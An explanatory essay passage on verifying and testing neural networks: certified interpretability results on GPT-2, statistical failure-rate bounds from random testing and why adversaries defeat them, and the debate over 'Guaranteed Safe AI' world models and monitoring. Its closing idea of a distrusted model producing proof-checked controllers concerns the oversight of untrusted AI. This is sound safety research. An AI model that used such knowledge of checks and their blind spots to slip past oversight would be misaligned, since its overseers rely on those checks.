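A language model accepts too many possible texts to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside it, must in the worst case try every text up to the permitted length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A verifier can avoid trying them all if it has a compact description of the inputs, such as a formal grammar or a box of embeddings.

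Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the second approach with GPT-2, a 2019 model whose small version has 124 million parameters. They let the numbers that represent each token vary slightly and tried to prove that parts of the model behave the same way across the whole range. One test used two attention heads, components that select which earlier words to use, to which earlier researchers had assigned the same role. Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its main target on all 60 prompts tested, but could certify this for the other head on only one prompt.

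The paper's certificates for deeper layers are weaker because they rest on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which is not a sound bound in the sense used here. The paper also derives a looser bound that is sound. No attack broke a certificate at the chosen safety factor, but two certificates failed at a lower one. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

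The region is also very small. At the radii Zhang and colleagues examined for whole prompts, it extends only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the original prompt is the only text the certificate covers.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions that do contain other wordings, surrounding each word with the smallest convex set that contains its synonyms. Verifiers could not handle a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff checked one layer at a time, in models with up to about two billion parameters. They checked whether a simpler network, which researchers use to interpret the layer, stays close to what the layer computes. Joining such proofs requires each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the region verified for the next layer. At one layer of GPT-2, the verified region was still about five times too small.

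Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. For those prompts, the property "the next token stays the same" is false, so even a better verifier could not prove it. This may also be the wrong property to verify, because a different next token is often harmless.

*ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, September 2026) also addresses the scaling problem. It aims to represent sets of values in a way that would suit large GPT models.

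These results are still far from covering deployed models. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the small GPT-2 and 2,800 times as many as the 355-million-parameter version. Certificates for a single next token also leave out most of what a deployed model does, since it may write thousands of tokens and then act on them.

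### Testing and statistical bounds

Developers of large models rely mainly on testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. Testing is one-sided in the opposite direction from verification. A failure that testers find is real, at least on the machine where they found it, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has none.

A verifier overestimates the set of possible outputs, while testing explores only part of it. For the example network, y = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), interval bound propagation shows that the minimum is at least −1. If the lowest output in a series of tests is 1.02, the minimum is at most 1.02. The true minimum, 1, lies between these bounds. Ladner and Althoff combine the two methods, using attacks to find a lower bound on the largest possible error and a verifier to find an upper bound.

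Random testing can also support a statistical claim. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it meets. The probability that n independent random trials all succeed is

(1 − p)^n.

If a model has failure rate p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The tester can do this for a model of any size without knowing its weights.

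After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 300,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, testers would need three billion trials without a failure. They would also have to recognise every failure and draw their test inputs from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

An adversary breaks the last of these conditions. Suppose the example network had to satisfy y > 1.001. It fails only when x1 is above about 0.9995, or at one point in 4,000. A thousand random tests would have a 78% chance of all passing, and the tester could then report a failure rate below 0.3%. The report would be correct, since the actual rate is 0.025%. But an adversary can set x1 to 1 and make the network fail every time.

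More random trials wouldn't change this, because the bound describes only randomly drawn inputs. Red-teamers can imitate attackers, but their attempts are not random draws from the inputs that future attackers will choose, so the bound doesn't apply. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because the program draws the noise itself, after the attacker has chosen the image. Kaulen and colleagues describe another statistical method, in the verifier NNV, that can handle larger networks than NNV's exact methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

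### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes quantitative guarantees for AI systems far more capable than the networks in these benchmarks. The guarantees would rely on a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. They would cover effects in the world and not just a network's outputs, but only if the world model is right.

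Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the most substantial critiques to be Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A common objection is that biology and other natural sciences have no complete set of rules from which to derive a proof, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. According to Hatfield-Dodds, the proposed proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

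Dickson also wrote that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that the position paper allows a specification to limit the probability of harm instead. This answer corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but the main difficulty remains, because a probability calculated from a wrong world model is wrong too.

As with intervals, the model only has to include everything that can happen, and it may also include things that can't. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct such an over-approximation of human psychology, and nobody has a good answer. A model that includes every way a person might react to a message must include being talked into something harmful, so a verifier would return "unknown" for almost any system that converses with people. A narrower model could leave out a reaction that some people do have, and "holds"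 would then be a false assurance.

A safety guarantee depends on the world model, so operators still need to monitor a system in use to know when the world stops behaving as modeled. Another commenter on the same post, who called the idea of useful sound approximations "risible", was mistaken to argue that monitoring would be pointless if the system's safety were guaranteed.

Max Tegmark, a co-author of the position paper, gives a more modest example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. A formal proof then showed that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The example works because everyone agrees on what addition is, which is rarely true of the tasks people give to language models.

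In the same talk, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But the bounds for drugs come from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring statistical evidence more than requiring proof. An AI system also faces attackers who choose its inputs, and drugs have no equivalent problem.

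The two sides agree most about ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified programs, but argues that this can't replace AI safety work and that restricting AI to such tools would be uncompetitive. For software, the "world" is a programming language and a processor, which people designed and can describe exactly. Writing proofs is also getting easier. Ladner and Althoff, like Murray, used AI tools to produce machine-checked proofs.

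The results for GPT-2 suggest that direct proofs about the largest language models are a long way off, but the proposal doesn't depend entirely on such proofs. A large model that nobody can verify could write a small controller with a proof certificate, and a simple checker could accept or reject it. People would still have to supply the specification and the world model, because they could not safely leave either to a model they distrust.
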